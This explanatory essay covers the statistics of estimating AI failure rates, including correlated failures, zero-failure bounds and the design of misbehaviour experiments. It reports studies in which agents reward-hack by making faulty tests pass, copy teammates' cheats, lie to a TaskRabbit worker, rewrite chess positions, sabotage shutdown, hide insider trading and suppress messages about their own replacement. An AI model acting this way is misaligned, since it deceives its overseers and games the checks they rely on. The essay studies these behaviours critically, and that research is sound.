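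Suppose the company with the file-clearing agent has 10,000 customers, each of whom runs one clean-up a day, and each clean-up has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting a live database. If the failures are independent, the company should expect three or four deletions a year, and more than a dozen would be very surprising. Now suppose the only danger is an unusual update to the servers' software that would make every copy of the agent mistake live databases for old files. If the chance of such an update is one in a million on any given day, the expected number of deletions is still three or four a year. But nearly every year would have none, and each year there would be about a one-in-2,700 chance that all 10,000 customers would lose a database on the same day.

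The failure rate is one in a million in both situations, so an individual customer faces the same risk in each. But the risk differs for the company and for an insurer that covers all its customers. They need to know how failures cluster as well as how often they occur.

The extinction example transfers to AI systems better than the geometric mean does. The geometric mean suits descendants because their numbers multiply, but lost databases add up from day to day, so there is no general reason to replace an agent's average failure rate with a geometric mean. The extinction example applies where a single loss would end the whole activity, which raises the separate question of how to act when a loss is irreversible.

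### Failures that spread between agents

Runs can also fail together because one failure leads to another, just as an infection, unlike lightning, can pass from one pram to the next. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether reward hacking spreads this way among AI agents that can see one another's work. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting the check's flaws instead of doing the task properly. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, and fixed the design and main predictions of each before running it.

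Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Agents were not allowed to tamper with the tests or write code for specific test inputs, and were supposed to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents either submitted correct code, which failed the faulty test, or reported the problem. Cheating agents made the faulty test pass. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the agents had identical weights.

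Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one agent planted to cheat in every round, 64 planted to submit honest work and 191 ordinary agents. The ordinary agents worked on one problem for five rounds, and each could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of ordinary agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30%, or about 57 agents, three rounds later. If each had cheated independently at the 2% rate, about four would have cheated.

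The gap between 44% and 2% may overstate the effect of exposure. After the first round, the agents' own behaviour determined who had a cheating neighbour, and cheating may have been easier on some problems than on others. The experiments in which Vaid controlled what the agents saw are stronger evidence. When the record of teammates' work included one cheat labelled as accepted, 96% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, compared with 44% when it included none. Seeing an accepted cheat also made two other models cheat more often: GPT-4.1's rate went up from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's went up from 17% to 58%.

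GPT-5.6 Luna cheated so often even without an example because a sentence in the instructions told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence and no record of teammates' work, 30 of 68 agents cheated. Without it, and with an empty record, 4 of 68 did. The comparison is imperfect because the first group worked alone and the second in teams. The sentence is a shared cause of the simpler kind, since a developer who puts it into every agent's instructions changes the behaviour of all of them at once.

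Catching a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with these warnings and 30% without them, so contact between agents can also make them fail less often.

Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The study therefore shows that runs of a model can depend strongly on one another, but it does not measure how strongly they do in ordinary use.

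Agents have also failed together outside such experiments. Redwood Research investigated an attack by hundreds of agents that had found a way to communicate, although their developer had meant to isolate them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is still unclear how strongly the failures spread, because the agents that found the shared message board were probably already exploring ways to cheat. The failures may have spread from one agent to another, or many agents may have shown the same propensity at once. Either way, counting them as hundreds of independent failures would be a mistake.

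## What one failure, or none, says about a failure rate

If an AI system's runs fail independently of one another, an evaluator can calculate how much a count of failures reveals about the true failure rate. The standard tool is the binomial model, which assumes that every run has the same probability *p* of failing and that no run affects another. The probability of exactly *k* failures in *n* runs is then

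P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* runs fail. The evaluator knows *k* and *n* and has to reason backwards to *p*.

### A clean test

Suppose the company with the file-clearing agent tests it on 10,000 clean-ups and finds no harmful runs. With *k* = 0, the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. If the agent's true failure rate were one in 1,000, about one in 22,000 such tests would find no harmful runs. If the rate were one in 100,000, about nine in ten would. The result is therefore strong evidence against a failure rate of one in 1,000, but almost no evidence against a rate of one in 100,000.

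By convention, statisticians draw the line at the rate that would produce a clean test 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in a 1983 article called "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" The company can be 95% confident that its agent's failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000. (The 95% describes the method. Whatever the true rate is, bounds calculated this way lie above it in at least 95% of tests.)

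Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, thought surgeons needed reminding of the rule as keyhole surgery grew rapidly. They collected published series of operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died because of a major injury to a blood vessel. The upper bounds on that risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12% per operation.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a contrast agent, a substance that makes organs easier to see on a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, 12 times the known risk of the old one. The old agent would have had a 78% chance of causing no serious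 reactions in 167 patients, so the new agent's record is little reason to prefer it.

### A single failure

When one of *n* runs fails, the data set a lower limit on the failure rate as well as an upper one. The 95% interval runs from about 0.025/*n*, the rate at which one or more failures would have a 2.5% probability, to about 5.6/*n*, the rate at which one or none would. One failure in 1,000 runs is therefore compatible with any rate from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, a roughly 220-fold range.

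The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes the multipliers for small numbers of deaths in *Lower and upper 95 percent confidence limit factors*. They work equally well for failed runs, as long as failures are rare and independent.

| Failures seen | Lower limit ÷ observed rate | Upper limit ÷ observed rate | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 5.57 | 220 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 3.61 | 30 |
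| 5 | 0.32 | 2.33 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.84 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 0.74 | 1.32 | 1.8 |

The first failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate only from 3/n to about 4.7/n, calculated in the same way as the rule of three. The lower bound changes far more, because it was zero before the failure. A single failure is therefore much more informative to someone who believed that the system practically never fails than to someone who already feared a high rate.

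### Refuting a strong claim

Suppose a developer claims that its agent deletes a live database in at most one run in a million, and an evaluator sees a deletion within the first 1,000 runs of a test. If the claim were true, the probability of any deletion in 1,000 runs would be at most 0.001, so either the claim is false or something very unlikely has happened. The evaluator still has only a vague idea of the true rate, but even the lower limit, 1 in 40,000, is 25 times the claimed rate.

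This argument requires the evaluator to have chosen the 1,000 runs before knowing how they would turn out. If 10,000 customers each run the agent 1,000 times, a true rate of one in a million would produce about ten deletions in those ten million runs. About ten customers would then lose a database even though the developer had told the truth, and those are the customers who complain. The runs must also be of the kind the claim covered. A deletion during 1,000 runs on deliberately mislabelled servers would not refute a claim about ordinary servers.

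### Two rival rates

An evaluator who doubts the claim still has to decide what to believe instead, and may have had good reasons for trusting the developer. Bayes' theorem combines those reasons with the test result:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose the agent's failure rate is either one in a million or one in 1,000, and the evaluator starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. Exactly one failure in 1,000 runs has a probability of 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.368, if the higher rate is correct. If the lower rate is correct, the probability is about 0.001. The result favours the higher rate by about 368 to 1. Multiplying by the starting odds of 1 to 99 gives about 3.7 to 1, so the probability of the higher rate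 rises from 1% to about 79%. (Whether 79% is enough to withdraw the agent depends on what a failure would cost.)

A test with no failures would have changed the evaluator's estimate much less. Such a result favours the lower rate by only about 2.7 to 1, so it would have cut the probability of the higher rate from 1% to about 0.4%. After one failure, the agent would need about 5,900 further runs without a failure to bring the probability of the higher rate back down to 1%.

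The 79% depends heavily on the starting odds. If they were 9,999 to 1 against the higher rate instead of 99 to 1, its probability after the same failure would be less than 4%. The 79% also depends on considering only two possible rates. A rate of one in 10,000 would make a single failure about 90 times as likely as the developer's rate does, so a fuller analysis would spread the probability over many possible rates.

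### Lightning in numbers

The same arithmetic applies to Maynard Smith's levitating infant. Suppose ordinary infants die with probability 1% and carriers of a harmful gene with probability 50%. If the first infant with the levitation gene dies and nobody knows why, the death favours the hypothesis that the gene is harmful by 0.5/0.01, or 50 to 1. Someone who had put the probability of harm at 10% should now put it at about 85%.

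Then a witness reports that lightning struck the pram. If lightning is equally likely to kill carriers and other infants, the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and the probability of harm goes back to 10%. Maynard Smith's conclusion therefore depends on the known, independent cause, not just on the sample size. If levitating infants tended to drift upwards in storms, so that lightning killed them ten times as often, the ratio would be 10 even though the cause was known.

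One life, like Sober's single coin toss, gives a poor estimate of a rate, but it can still help distinguish between two hypotheses that make very different predictions. An unexplained death is stronger evidence than a survival. Each carrier who lives favours the hypothesis that the gene is harmless by only about 2 to 1, and it would take six survivors to outweigh one unexplained death.

An evaluator who attributes a harmful run to bad luck needs to identify a cause that would have been just as likely to affect a safe system, like the lightning in Maynard Smith's example. Without such a cause, the run is evidence that the system is unsafe.

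### Many runs of one prompt

These calculations assume that each run is a new random sample of the work the system will do. Running the same prompt many times breaks that assumption. Each prompt has its own elicitation probability, which is the probability that a sampled answer to that prompt shows a given behaviour. Repeating one prompt therefore doesn't directly measure the probability for any other prompt.

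In an extreme case, one prompt in 100 might always make a model misbehave while the rest never do. An evaluator who picks one prompt at random and runs it 10,000 times has a 99% chance of seeing no failures. The rule of three would put the failure rate at 3 in 10,000 or less, although the true rate across all prompts is 1 in 100. Another evaluator who ran 10,000 different prompts once each would see about 100 failures.

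Most tests fall between these two. If an evaluator makes *m* runs of each prompt, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt, then *n* runs in total are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent runs. With 100 prompts, 100 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 runs are worth about 198. If the prompt settles the result completely, ρ is 1 and they are worth only 100, so a clean test would give an upper bound of about 3% instead of 0.03%.

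A related problem is how to interpret scores on benchmarks, the standard question sets that developers use to compare models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalised accuracy is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. Repeating the same questions gives a more precise figure for benchmark accuracy, but evaluators need more questions to estimate generalised accuracy.

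### Rates too low to test

Safety engineers recognized decades ago that tests without failures are limited evidence of reliability. A common requirement for critical systems in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, which is less excessive than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that a system that just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

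They asked how much failure-free testing would show that software had reached such a level. In their model, failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate. For an observer with no earlier beliefs about that rate, the probability that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another *t* is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. Even odds of lasting another billion hours require a billion hours without a failure first, which would take a single copy about 114,000 years.

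Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar result at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for its first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. They also found that systems that rarely receive inputs are easier to test. If a system receives one input a month in service and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait with one copy falls to 16 days. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so engineers can't shorten its testing this way.

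For an AI system, the rule of three requires three billion clean, independent runs to support a claim of at most one failure in a billion. A developer can run many copies at once, but at one cent a run the test would cost $30 million, and a person or a program would have to judge every result. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that fast, cheap computers had made very long tests feasible, but added that doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to the "oracle", whatever decides if an output is correct. If an automatic grader misses half of all failures, the bound from 10,000 apparently clean runs doubles from 3 to 6 in 10,000. If it misses every failure of a certain kind, the test gives no bound on that kind.

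Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less. In test data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that often cause failures are found early, and those that remain cause them rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a developer cannot simply assume that a system's clean record applies to the patched version.

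Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most of them agree on. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and independently, then two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli accept that calculation but object that testing cannot establish independence. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Even a century of testing with no joint failure would not rule out a joint failure rate of one in ten million hours. A developer who adds a second AI model to check an agent's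 actions has the same problem, since a request that misleads the agent may also mislead the checker.

### Prior evidence

None of this means that engineers can never justify a very low failure rate, but test results alone will not be enough. Littlewood and Strigini's formula has a more general version for an observer who already has some evidence:

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

The numbers *a* and *b* describe what the observer believed before the test. When *a* is 1, an observer who has seen t₀ hours without a failure gives the system even odds of surviving another b + t₀ hours. If *b* is a million hours, a test of 1,000 hours without a failure raises that figure from 1,000,000 to only 1,001,000. Nearly all the observer's confidence came before the test, so it needs separate justification.

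Winkler and colleagues show how much difference a prior can make. Before looking at the 167 patients given the new contrast agent, they assumed that its average risk was the same as the old agent's and that there was a 95% chance its risk was less than five times that level. After the clean record, there was a 95% probability that the risk was below 0.11%, whereas the rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%. But their best estimate of the risk also fell to 0.022%, about a seventh of the old agent's, even though the old agent would probably have had a clean record too. The estimate fell so far because their prior, although its average was reasonable, put most of its weight on risks very close to zero, and with events this rare the shape of the prior can matter more than the data.

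They also warn that an upper bound is not always the cautious choice. A newborn tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 healthy babies had correctly tested negative. If the rule-of-three bound is used as the test's false-positive rate, the baby has just under a 2% chance of having the disorder. If the rate is instead the average of a prior informed by medical experts and updated with the 13,000 results, the chance is about 5%. Overstating the false-positive rate made a real illness look less likely. Similarly, an operator who assumes the highest plausible false-positive rate for a program that monitors an AI agent will take the program's alarms too lightly. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such bounds also compounds their pessimism.

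Developers often cite earlier successes as evidence that a new product will be reliable. If a method of building software has produced *n* products that all met their reliability target, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will meet it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, the next product still has a one in ten chance of missing its target. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure the resemblance. A developer who treats an earlier AI model's good behaviour as evidence about its successor has to make the same assumption.

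### Reasoning about design

Engineers can also reason about how a system works. *Design for Validation* proposes building systems that engineers can validate rigorously and whose reliability does not depend directly on quantities nobody can measure accurately. Formal proof is the strongest tool for this because it can cover inputs that no test has tried. Littlewood and Strigini object to relying on it because a proof may contain a mistake, and even a correct proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

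In their later article, they explain that good practice in finding and excluding faults is evidence that a program may have no relevant faults, but not direct evidence for any particular failure rate above zero. They call the chance that a program has no such faults its "probability of perfection". They also complain that industry has collected little data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. Perfection is hard to claim for a language model that samples its output, because many unwanted answers have a small but non-zero probability. It is easier to claim for a simple piece of software around the model.

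Littlewood and Strigini did not set a fixed limit on how low a failure rate engineers can demonstrate, although other writers have said they did. They recommend designing the system around a complex program so that the program doesn't have to be almost perfect. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, for example, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate safety mechanisms. The company with the file-clearing agent could likewise install a short access rule that blocks deletions on any server with a live database. Its engineers might be able to prove that the rule works as written, but they would still have to check that the servers correctly report which databases are live.

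## Experiments that measure how often AI models misbehave

To use the binomial model, an evaluator needs to know how many runs there were and how many failed. Some of the best-known evidence of AI misbehaviour consists of single striking cases reported without either number. Experimenters can get both numbers by running a model thousands of times under conditions they control. But those conditions are often far from ordinary use, and the experimenters may have adjusted them until the model misbehaved.

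### Lessons from the study of ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. An AI system schemes if it covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They take the risk of scheming seriously but argue that the evidence so far is too weak to support strong claims either way.

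The ape research began with great excitement. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". This looked like evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings, but nobody had worked out how often a chimpanzee that signed all day would produce an apt pair by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, recorded every interaction between Nim and the trainers and counted the signs. He found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funders withdrew from the field.

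Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of scheming research. Many of its claims rest on anecdotes. Studies often lack a hypothesis and a control condition, so readers can't tell how often the behaviour would have appeared anyway. Researchers have no clear theory of what distinguishes scheming from following a confusing instruction. They also describe their results with words such as "pretending" and "willing", which imply beliefs and desires that the experiments have not established.

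Their example of a distorted anecdote comes from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4. The model got past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, by persuading a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve it. It told the worker it was a person with poor eyesight. The New York Times later covered the story in an article headlined "How Could AI Destroy Humanity". People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model, which could not do so itself. The researcher did not suggest the lie, so the case is still evidence that GPT-4 could devise a useful one. It is much weaker evidence that the model would have planned and carried out the scheme unaided.

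Even when the misbehaviour is real, counting how often it happens can change how we judge a model. In one experiment, models played chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and the researchers reported that OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1 "often" hacked the game. o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games and R1 in 8%. A single example from each model would have hidden this ninefold difference. Summerfield and colleagues accept the word "often" for o3, but they object that the researchers' definition of hacking included unexpected moves, which may simply have been bad ones.

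A control condition can show whether a test's frightening scenario affects the result. Suppose a model is told to achieve a goal at all costs and also to shut itself down, and it sometimes avoids the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving the model the same kind of conflict in a harmless setting, such as an instruction to recommend one dessert alongside information that another is better. If it wavers just as often over desserts, the shutdown test shows that the model has difficulty with contradictory instructions but provides little evidence about self-preservation. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a real case of this kind. One study reported that models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when told to allow it, and a later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task.

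### A single case as proof of possibility

Researchers who publish single cases often defend them as existence proofs, which show that a behaviour is possible but not how common it is. In one experiment, a model managing a stock portfolio traded on an insider tip and hid the reason from its manager. The researchers called this an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how likely such behaviour was in practice.

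A single incident can show that a model has a capability, just as seeing an infant hover above its pram once would show that it can levitate. It can also disprove an absolute claim. If a developer says that its model always follows its rules, one breach proves the developer wrong, and no control group is needed. Red-teaming, the deliberate search for a model's failures, usually tests a claim of this sort.

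Summerfield and colleagues reply with the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. One call isn't enough to tell whether the player is cheating or made an honest mistake, so a spectator would need to see whether the wrong calls form a pattern. Similarly, a single harmful answer may come from a lasting tendency or from random variation that the circumstances happened to provoke. They want the same standard of evidence even when the stakes are high.

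The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they are defending different claims. The bad call proves that the player can get a call wrong, which nobody doubted. A single example is most valuable when people doubted that the behaviour could occur and it is too elaborate to be an accident, but even then it doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs. Gupta and colleagues therefore ask for different evidence depending on whether a claim is about a model's behaviour, its practical effects or its internal causes.

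### Changing one condition at a time

In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, most of whom also work at the UK AI Security Institute, set out to provide the controls that earlier work lacked. They tested 23 language models in 11 simulated workplaces, each with an opportunity for "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning something people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. In another, a spam filter could discard a security alert about an AI system.

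The researchers varied 12 features of these workplaces, which they called factors. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a system that misbehaves in order to achieve something:

- whether the model had a stated goal
- whether its goal conflicted with people's goals
- whether it faced a threat such as replacement
- whether anyone would review its actions
- whether the misbehaviour would work
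- whether its written reasoning was private

The other six were non-strategic. They included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions to act independently or consult people, the amount of irrelevant material and the scenario's date.

For each run, the researchers chose the value of every factor at random, independently of the others, so runs with and without a threat differed in the other factors only by chance. They collected 628,653 runs, and another language model judged each one against a written description of the misbehaviour. They had published their research questions and planned analysis beforehand, and they list the few changes they made later.

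Randomising the factors in a test helps to distinguish between explanations that would fit the same overall rate of misbehaviour. A model that resists shutdown in an elaborate test may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the researchers may have stumbled on a prompt that confuses it. A sufficiently odd prompt can make a model do almost anything. If removing only the threat of shutdown makes the model interfere with people's plans less often, self-preservation becomes a more plausible explanation.

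### Why the results are in odds

Järviniemi and colleagues estimated the effect of each factor with a logistic regression, a standard model for outcomes that either happen or don't:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)))

P is the probability of misbehaviour, *b* is a baseline for the particular model and workplace, and each *c* is the effect of the value that one factor takes in that run. The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

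P / (1 − P) = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Adding a number inside the exponential multiplies the odds, so a factor that adds 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) doubles them at any baseline.

A rise from 1% to 2% almost exactly doubles the odds, from 1:99 to 2:98. A rise from 33% to 50% also doubles them, from about 1:2 to 1:1. The regression treats these rises as equally strong effects, although the first is one percentage point and the second is 17. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first increases the odds about fivefold and the second by only 17%.

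Odds ratios suit comparisons between models that misbehave at very different rates. They are less useful for judging danger, for which an evaluator also needs the baseline rate. A condition that doubles the odds of a one-in-a-million failure leaves it at about two in a million.

The regression also simplifies by assuming that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount regardless of the others. The researchers looked briefly for combinations that broke this rule and found nothing significant. They also ran some set-ups 30 times each to see how much of the variation was predictable. On average, a regression with extra details of each workplace accounted for about half of the predictable variation, and the 12 factors alone often accounted for much less.

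### What changed the models' behaviour

To compare the strategic factors with the rest, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how much each group improved the regression's fit to the data. They calculated the strategic factors' share of the improvement as

(A − B + C) / 2C

where A is the improvement from the strategic factors alone, B the improvement from the non-strategic factors alone and C the improvement from all 12 together. If A were 60, B 50 and C 100, for example, the share would be 55%. The formula gives each group the average of what it contributes alone and what it adds when the other is already present.

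For the 17 models with enough data, the strategic factors' share was slightly over half on average, and for most models it lay between 30% and 70%. It showed no clear trend as models became more capable. The researchers say it is unclear whether half is high or low, but the result suggests that misbehaviour in these tests involved both confusion and strategy.

The rate of misbehaviour changed most when the model was given a goal, faced a goal conflict, was told to avoid misaligned behaviour, or was told to act independently or to consult people. Of the cases where a stated goal or a goal conflict clearly affected one model in one workplace, 92% were increases in misbehaviour. We would expect this consistency if the tendency belongs to the models in general rather than to one odd test. The rate depended little on whether the misbehaviour would succeed, which is some evidence against the idea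 that the models were calculating consequences. But the clues about success were often subtle, and the models may have missed them.

The most consistent trend was that more capable models reacted more strongly to goal conflict. Much of this trend came from one workplace, in which a user asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost never withheld the email when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user to confirm first, which may have been sensible caution. When the researchers repeated the analysis without this workplace and three others where the misbehaviour might have had an innocent explanation, the effect of goal conflict shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models.

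A single rate can summarise a model's behaviour poorly. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B withheld the chip email in only 9 of 3,113 runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 1,522 of 2,569, or 59%. In a different workplace, the models reviewed records of other AI runs and had to stop a product's release if they found reward hacking. In 7,107 of 7,118 runs, Llama recommended the release despite reward hacking, while Haiku did so in 9 of 1,971. Two evaluators who each used only one of these workplaces would therefore rank the models in opposite orders. The failures may also differ in kind, because many models had not read all the records they were supposed to review.

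### Tests adjusted until something goes wrong

The first versions of these workplaces typically produced no misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore changed them until some appeared, sometimes taking around a dozen attempts. They warn that this common practice can lead to circular analysis, in which researchers use the same behaviour both to select a test and to draw conclusions from it.

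Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a test that includes a threat to the AI, runs each version 50 times and keeps the one with the most failures. If the true failure rate is 2% in every version, the chosen one will typically show about three failures, or 6%. The researcher then removes the threat and runs that version another 50 times. The expected number of failures is now one, even if the threat had no effect. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The researcher could easily mistake the drop for evidence that the model had been trying to preserve itself.

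Also rerunning the version with the threat would correct for this kind of luck, but not for the effect of exact wording. Some versions happen to provoke failures because of how they are phrased, so almost any change to the wording can lower the failure rate, whether it removes a threat or changes the company's name.

Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by testing each change on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models. They kept changes that raised the average rate across those combinations, instead of perfecting one combination that they expected to cause trouble, so they think their comparisons between factors are fairly safe. Some bias may remain because they ran combinations with goal conflicts and threats more often than others and so got more feedback on them.

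The choice of questions can also introduce selection bias. Research on emergent misalignment has found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the original study used eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards for "showcasing interesting behavior". The study's control, a model trained on secure code, did not show the problem. But questions picked because one model answers them badly will tend to exaggerate both its failure rate and its difference from the control.

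Another control is to train a model on odd but harmless material. Gupta and colleagues trained a small Llama model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers were misaligned. With toilet-themed material, the figure was 4.5%. Researchers who attribute bad behaviour to insecure code therefore need to show that the code has an effect beyond that of unusual training alone.

The number of failures depends on how researchers count them. Most of these experiments use a language model to judge the answers. Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers several times, using different judge models and slightly different rules for borderline scores, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. More runs would not narrow that range, because its source is the definition of a failure, not chance.

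An AI judge and human raters can also give similar scores for different reasons. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios and compared some of their AI judge's scores with those of human raters, finding a correlation of 0.84. When a model did badly, however, the judge and the raters seldom identified the same faults. A pass rate may therefore be fairly reliable even though the judge's explanation of a particular failure is not.

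### Propensities with an ideal band

Experiments like these measure how conditions affect a particular behaviour. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead try to measure each system's propensity on a scale that applies across tasks. A system can succeed at a task only if its propensity falls within what they call the ideal band, which is wider for some tasks than for others.

In one example, a system must choose the pot with more money but has a preference for red or blue. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can have a much stronger preference for red and still choose correctly. The band of preferences that allow a correct choice is wider in the second task, but a system with no preference for red should succeed at both.

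Simply multiplying two S-shaped curves does not give that result. The peak of the hill would be lower for a narrow band, as if even a perfectly suited system would often fail. The researchers therefore rescale the formula:

P = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

As before, σ is the logistic function, θ the propensity, *l* and *u* the band's limits and *a* the steepness. The new term *r* is half the band's width. The division makes the probability of success exactly 1 at the centre of the band, and the adjusted steepness a′ keeps it close to one half at the limits. For a band from −3 to 1 with *a* equal to 1, the probability is 1 at −1, about 0.54 at either limit and about 0.04 at 3. If there is no upper limit, the formula becomes the standard one for capabilities, in which more capability always raises the probability of success.

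To estimate a propensity, the researchers had a language model assign each question a band according to a written scale. They then found the value of θ that made the system's right and wrong answers most probable. They did this for 12 models and four traits: preference for red over blue, attitude to risk, extraversion, and giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. They also gave the models instructions that pushed each trait in either direction, in steps from −3 to +3.

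In most cases, the measured propensity followed the instructions closely, with a correlation of 0.9 or more. One exception was Nvidia's Nemotron, whose extraversion hardly responded. Without instructions, the models differed widely. On the risk scale, where negative numbers mean risk-seeking, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 and Nemotron −0.05. A developer who measures a model's default propensity therefore can't assume it will stay the same once a customer adds instructions. In the analogy between genotypes and models, a product's genotype also includes the instructions that come with it.

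The researchers also tested whether propensities helped to predict success on six existing benchmarks not designed to measure them. Their predictor already used information about the capabilities each question required. They added information about the propensities it called for and measured the improvement by AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. On benchmarks the predictor had not been trained on, AUROC rose slightly, by 0.019 on average, and it rose for 10 of the 12 models. On new questions from benchmarks it had been trained on, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

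### From the test to ordinary use

*Propensity Inference* reports unsanctioned behaviour in 132,669 runs, or 21% of them. The 21% doesn't show how often AI models misbehave in their work, because Järviniemi and colleagues adjusted the workplaces to provoke misbehaviour, put a goal conflict in about three-quarters of the runs and a threat of replacement in about half, and ran some models far more often than others. A different mix of models and conditions would have given a different overall rate, and they note that no particular mix is the natural one to use.

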